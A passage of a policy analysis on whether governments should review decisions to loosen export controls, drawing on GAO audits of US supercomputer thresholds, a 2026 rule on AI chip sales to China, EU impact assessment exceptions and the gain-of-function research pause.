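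The same reasoning applies to tightening. Suppose the chips are already on sale, two periods of benefits remain, none of the harm has occurred, and new evidence raises p to 0.3. Continuing to sell has an expected value of 20 − 30 = −10, so a permanent ban, worth 0, is better. But there is a 70 percent chance that the ban would needlessly give up 20, so an immediate, perfect review would be worth 14, more than the 12 for the original decision to loosen.

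The government shouldn't let sales continue during that review, because the harm would be hard to reverse. It could instead suspend sales for one period and resume them if the chips prove harmless. The suspension is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 if all the customers come back, 3.5 if only half do, and no more than a permanent ban if none do. The review should therefore start by finding out how long the customers will wait.

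## How have such reviews worked in practice?

In 1997 the United States began requiring something close to a review before loosening controls on computer exports. The President had to justify to Congress any rise in a key threshold for sales to countries such as China. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined six of these justifications between 1999 and 2006 and found fault with all of them, but the thresholds still rose.

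### The 1998 defence act

Officials measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992, any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a history written for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. In the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, military buyers needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS and civilian buyers for those above 7,000.

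Some computers reached military users anyway. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons centre. In 1997 a distributor in Hong Kong allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese army research institute without a licence.

That November, Congress tightened the rules in the defence authorisation act for 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If any of several agencies, including the Defense, Energy and State Departments, objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

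The President could raise this notification level, but only after sending Congress a report. According to the text of the act in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, the report had to cover at least three subjects:

- how far computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries
- all the militarily significant uses of computers at the new level
- the effect of those uses on American national security.

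These subjects mainly concern the harm from mistaken loosening. The act didn't require the report to cover what the lost sales were worth, who would bear the consequences of an error, or what finding would lead the government to lower the level again. It dealt sensibly with secrecy by requiring an unclassified report but allowing a classified supplement.

### The waiting period

Originally, a new notification level could take effect only 180 days after the President's report. *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000) shows that this wait didn't apply to the licence threshold. In August 2000 President Clinton raised that threshold for the third tier from 20,000 to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, but the notification level didn't rise from 12,500 to 28,000 until 26 February 2001. In the meantime, a company selling a 25,000-MTOPS computer to China no longer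 automatically needed a licence, but it still had to give notice, and a department that objected could still require a licence.

Computers were improving so fast that the administration reviewed its thresholds every six months, which was about how long a new threshold took to come into effect. By the time the 28,000 threshold took effect in February 2001, the President had already announced a further increase.

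A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *HR 3680 IH*, would have cut the wait to 30 days. Congress set it at 60 days in October 2000. In May 2003 the House rejected a repeal of the whole procedure by 217 votes to 207. In 2017 President Trump delegated the reports to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also runs the controls.

### Six reports to Congress

The licence threshold kept rising under the new law. Between 1993 and January 2002, presidents revised the controls seven times, and the threshold rose nearly a thousandfold.

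| Report to Congress | New licence threshold for civilian buyers in countries such as China | GAO's main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| **July 1999** | 12,300 MTOPS | Did not fully address the required subjects |
| **February 2000** | 20,000 MTOPS | Left out clusters of computers, some military uses and the effect on security |
| **August 2000** | 28,000 MTOPS | The same |
| **January 2001** | 85,000 MTOPS | Left out some military uses and the effect on security |
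| **December 2001** | 190,000 MTOPS | Availability claim was wrong, and the other two subjects lacked proper assessment |
| **February 2006** | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure | Did not fully address any of the three subjects |

GAO's criticism did not always mean that it thought the old threshold worked. In *Export Controls* (2000), GAO called the whole system ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, while the licence threshold for a single machine was 28,000 MTOPS. GAO criticised the President's reports for not mentioning this.

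The reports' discussion of military uses also relied on a 1998 Stanford University study. Its authors had concluded that neither they nor the government knew enough to say which countries could make productive use of powerful computers for particular military purposes. Officials have a similar gap in their knowledge about AI chips.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the next report did discuss clusters. But by then officials had concluded that they could no longer control computer hardware, and GAO said they hadn't adequately assessed other ways to control it.

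### The rise to 190,000 MTOPS

The clearest example of how the procedure failed is the December 2001 report on raising the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. Officials justified the increase by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and they named ten companies that would produce the servers.

GAO's auditors contacted the companies for *Export Controls* (2002). As of May 2002, only Unisys was making such a server. Other companies said they wouldn't introduce one that year, or had no plans to, because there was little software or demand for it. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter.

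Even one in ten overstates how relevant the evidence was to the legal question, which was about availability from other countries. Unisys is an American company, and none of the five foreign manufacturers on the list made the server.

The prediction had come from the industry. The effort to change the threshold began with a letter from a coalition of computer companies co-chaired by Unisys's director of government affairs. Unisys had an interest in the answer, though this doesn't show that it misled anyone. Commerce officials looked at manufacturers' websites and met industry representatives. They didn't carry out the formal assessment of foreign availability that their regulations provide for, because the industry had made its case informally. Senior officials also told GAO that the department lacked the resources for such assessments.

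The President's report gave general examples of military uses, such as weapons design and code-breaking, but little detail on what a computer between 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS could do that a slower one could not. Defense officials said a complete list of uses might be impossible to compile. They also said the market, and what the administration thought it could control, had determined the new threshold.

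GAO pointed out that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs. That figure includes work that ran on computers below 85,000 MTOPS, which buyers could already get without a licence, so it doesn't measure the effect of the change. If those slower computers met 96 percent of the department's needs, for example, the change would affect only another 2 percent. Neither GAO nor the President's report had a figure for this difference.

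The President's report was weaker still on national security. It stated that the computers would have little or no value to countries without the knowledge and experience to use them. It didn't discuss China and Russia, which the previous administration had reported to Congress in 2000 had that knowledge and experience. A 2001 study by the Energy Department's nuclear security agency had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would help China's weapons designers look for gaps in their nuclear programmes. Separate laws required regular studies of how exported technology affected American security, but the Defense Department hadn't completed them.

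### What the departments replied

The Commerce Department rejected GAO's conclusions. It said the administration had reviewed the matter thoroughly, with advice from other departments, the intelligence community and foreign governments. It conceded that the market for Itanium servers might have developed more slowly than expected, but argued that clusters of mass-produced processors were making powerful computing widely available anyway. It also complained that the subjects required by the 1998 act were too static to capture such trends.

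The State Department was more candid, accepting that the analysis had several shortcomings but denying that they invalidated its main finding, that nobody could effectively control high-performance computers any longer. It said most nuclear weapons design could be done on uncontrolled machines, though it might take slightly longer. Los Alamos and Livermore, two American nuclear weapons laboratories, were moving to networks and clusters of ordinary machines.

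If that was right, the decision was reasonable and GAO had shown only that the report about it was badly written. Commerce had some success quoting GAO's own statement from 2000 that clusters made the controls ineffective.

GAO answered that clusters could be slower and harder to run than a complete machine, and that raising the threshold let buyers avoid these problems by purchasing one. An internal Defense Department study in October 2001 had found that clusters didn't match the overall performance of American companies' stand-alone systems. The department's offices disagreed about whether this made the controls worth keeping.

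Both sides therefore accepted that clusters worked but were inferior. They disagreed about how much an adversary lost by having to use one. "Slightly longer" could mean a week or a year, and nobody estimated the delay. The President's report was the obvious place for that estimate, but it only promised that officials would consider clusters in a later review.

### Was the loosening wrong?

There is stronger evidence that officials justified the increase badly than that they should not have made it. GAO called the decision "analytically weak" and apparently "premature", which is a weaker criticism than saying it did harm.

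Faster desktop computers soon made the old threshold of 85,000 MTOPS hard to defend. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktops in 2004 had between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. In theory, 16 to 32 of them would add up to 190,000, although a real cluster would lose some of that power in coordinating the work. A government that still required a licence for every machine above 85,000 would have restricted a more convenient source of computing power that a competent laboratory could assemble from desktops.

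But the forecast was too early, at least for small systems. Officials had expected large numbers of computers above 190,000 MTOPS by early 2002, yet in May 2006 the Defense Department wrote that small mass-produced systems "will soon exceed" that level.

Waiting would probably have done little harm. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for sales to China. The licence requirement therefore blocked few sales, though it may have discouraged some buyers from applying. American companies were also in little danger of losing customers to Japan, the other leading exporter, which sold no such computers to China, Russia or India that year.

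The high approval rate weakens the case for the restriction too, because a rule that allows nearly every sale can't keep many computers from a rival. The restriction's main value lay in the licence conditions, such as where the buyer had to keep the machine and how it could be used, but even these were hard to enforce. More than 700 checks on exported computers in China were outstanding, some of them for machines no longer advanced enough to be controlled, and the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit.

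Either error may therefore have done little harm. A short delay to telephone ten companies would still have been worthwhile, because the calls would have taken almost no effort and could have corrected the main factual claim. Finding out whether the computers harmed American security would have been much harder, and the government never completed the studies that might have shown it.

### Why the reviews changed so little

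The act delayed a new notification level for a fixed period after the President sent a report, regardless of the report's quality. Officials sent the report on 28 December 2001, and the change took effect on 5 March 2002. GAO published its assessment on 2 August, nearly five months later. Congress could have intervened before then, but only without the audit meant to inform its decision.

GAO suggested that Congress require full compliance before any further increase. GAO's page on the 2002 audit lists that suggestion as closed and not implemented.

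The requirement to assess *all* military uses also made compliance unrealistic. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that the Defense Department called an exhaustive list impractical because military uses were so varied and computers changed so quickly. GAO replied that the administration should have told Congress this or asked it to change the law, neither of which it had done.

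A narrower requirement might have produced better evidence. For the 2006 increase, a working group examined 94 powerful computers that the US government had used for military and nuclear research in 2004. The sample was imperfect, since a rival could do useful work on machines the United States no longer wanted, but it gave officials something concrete to assess. Defense officials suggested that a study of selected uses would help Congress more than a complete list, but the President's report contained neither.

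It also omitted some facts that would have been easy to include. Since the 2002 increase, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions. At the new level, 28 of them would have needed no licence and faced no conditions. Officials had also identified 15 types of computer that would no longer need a licence after the change, although Commerce said larger configurations still would.

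The evidence on availability had improved since 2002 but still had gaps. Officials used the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers in which 360 of the 500 systems were clusters by late 2005. Its entries are self-reported, and GAO couldn't confirm how many the government had checked. Commerce replied that agencies had compared the rankings with the military's own tests and found consistent results. That is reasonable support for the ranking, but officials hadn't documented how they used the data to choose 0.75 as the threshold.

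The audits had one clear success. GAO had said since 2000 that MTOPS was an outdated measure, and in 2004 the Commerce Department convened a panel of experts, as GAO had recommended. The panel agreed on MTOPS's replacement, which better distinguished specialised machines from ordinary commercial ones. The experts could solve this technical problem without agreeing on how much a faster computer would help China.

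The reports continued after that. Obama's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Regarding High-Performance Computer Export Controls* announced a threshold of 3.0 weighted teraflops, four times the 2006 level. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) dates the accompanying report to March 2012. The government sent another in June 2016, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

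### The chip rule of January 2026

The January 2026 rule loosened controls on H200s with less published justification than the computer reports had contained. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the change was necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. It didn't explain how selling chips to China would secure those benefits or say whether Chinese buyers could get equivalent chips elsewhere. It estimated the extra paperwork but not the effect on Chinese AI capability.

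The 1998 act covers digital computers, and the January rule mentions no report under it. The public had no chance to comment before the rule took effect. The law on export controls exempts such rules from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delay before taking effect. The October 2000 rule on computers also skipped advance comment, on the grounds that it concerned military or foreign affairs, but a separate law still made the President explain that change to Congress.

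The Bureau of Industry and Security had also posted no supporting documents in the January rule's online docket when the Federal Register's system checked it on 22 January, a week after the rule took effect. The docket contained no comments and wasn't open for any. Officials may have had a classified assessment. If so, they could have published an unclassified summary, as the 1998 act required for computers.

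The rule is also a milder loosening than the computer changes. Raising the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS removed the licence requirement for many machines, whereas a company that wants to sell H200s to China still needs a licence and must meet several conditions:

- The chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.
- Making chips for China must not use factory capacity needed for similar or better chips for American customers.
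- Neither the buyer nor anyone using the chips remotely may be a military or military-intelligence user.
- The seller must describe the buyer's security and customer checks, and list remote users from China and seven other places.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on models trained on them to undisclosed users without American permission.

These conditions partly address the earlier worry about what remains after a sale. A rule against passing on trained models is better than no rule, but American officials will struggle to enforce it inside China. Copying a model's weights is much easier to hide than moving a supercomputer, and inspectors had trouble checking even supercomputers.

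A different weakness is that the limit on shipments to China, half of a product's American sales to date, depends on American demand and not on how many chips a Chinese developer would need to reach the frontier. If Americans have bought chips with the computing power of 2 million H200s, the company can ship the equivalent of up to 1 million to China, subject to the other conditions. If Americans buy the equivalent of another million, the limit rises by half a million.

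The Bureau of Industry and Security says it designed the conditions partly to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. This standard is very lenient, because ChinaTalk puts the American lead at about fifteen to one. China could receive several times its current supply without overtaking the United States, and a Chinese laboratory could reach the frontier long before the country as a whole caught up.

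Case-by-case review could still stop a dangerous sale if officials ask the right questions about each application. But the public can't see those decisions, and officials who look at applications one at a time can miss their combined effect. The same problem arose with computers, so Congress asked in 1999 for annual studies of the cumulative impact of technology exports.

The results so far provide little evidence about whether the January decision was right, because few of the approved chips had arrived by July. If deliveries stay that low, neither side will be able to claim the rule as a test of the policy.

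Congress may now take part of the decision away from the administration. The AI Overwatch Act, which had not passed by early December 2026, is due to go into the annual defence bill, as the computer rules did in 1997. The 1998 act let the President loosen a control after explaining why, whereas the new one would ban sales of more advanced chips for at least 18 months. That would avoid relying on the quality of a report, but it would also mean that no report is produced.

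Officials also skipped advance comment when they tightened the controls. The November 2026 rule on rented chips took effect before its comment period had closed. They had a better reason for haste then, since a long warning would have let companies rush chips to the data centres the rule was about to cover. A company warned of a loosening has much less opportunity to defeat it and, if anything, will wait for the easier rules. The government therefore has a stronger case for acting before it takes comments when it tightens controls than when it loosens them.

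### European proposals without impact assessments

The European Commission normally publishes an impact assessment and consults the public before proposing important laws. Its guidelines allow exceptions, including for urgency. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticised the Commission's use of these exceptions.

Anjinho's findings covered three sets of proposals: to reduce companies' duties to report on sustainability and check their supply chains, to loosen environmental conditions on farm subsidies, and to strengthen laws against migrant smuggling. The Commission had treated all of them as urgent and prepared them without full impact assessments. She found procedural shortcomings that amounted to maladministration, and asked the Commission to apply its rules more predictably and explain its exceptions.

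She didn't judge whether the proposals themselves were wrong, because that was outside her role. Farmers were protesting across Europe when the Commission proposed the agricultural changes, and a government may reasonably accept less analysis in order to respond quickly. But an exception for urgency is easy to abuse, because the officials who want to move quickly also decide whether the matter is urgent.

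Her inquiry, like GAO's audits, came too late. The farm changes had been law for about a year and a half when she published her findings, and the Ombudsman can't overturn a law. A review can affect a decision only if someone checks the review before the decision takes effect.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

The American government did wait for a review of gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger properties. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for new experiments that were reasonably likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air among mammals. Supporters said such work could help people prepare for pandemics, while critics feared that an accident could start one.

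The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, commissioned a consultancy called Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits. Its report, completed in 2016, was about a thousand pages long. Gryphon found that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict reliably how often accidents would cause infections. It therefore concentrated on relative risk, for example by comparing an accident involving a modified virus with one involving the natural strain.

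This helped identify which experiments added most to the danger, even though nobody could measure how likely a pandemic was. A review of chip exports could similarly rank buyers, quantities and types of access by risk without an exact estimate of what an H200 adds.

In May 2016 a federal advisory board, drawing on the study, recommended that only a small subset of the research face additional review. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and adopted a narrower restriction, a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals individually before funding them.

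The review took more than three years, far longer than the 60 days allowed for computers. The pause may have prevented some useful research, although NIH exempted several projects. A similar delay for chips would last longer than a generation of hardware. The longer wait was easier to defend for viruses, because an escaped pathogen can't be recalled and a virus doesn't become obsolete in two years.

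The study did not settle the dispute permanently. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a new policy.
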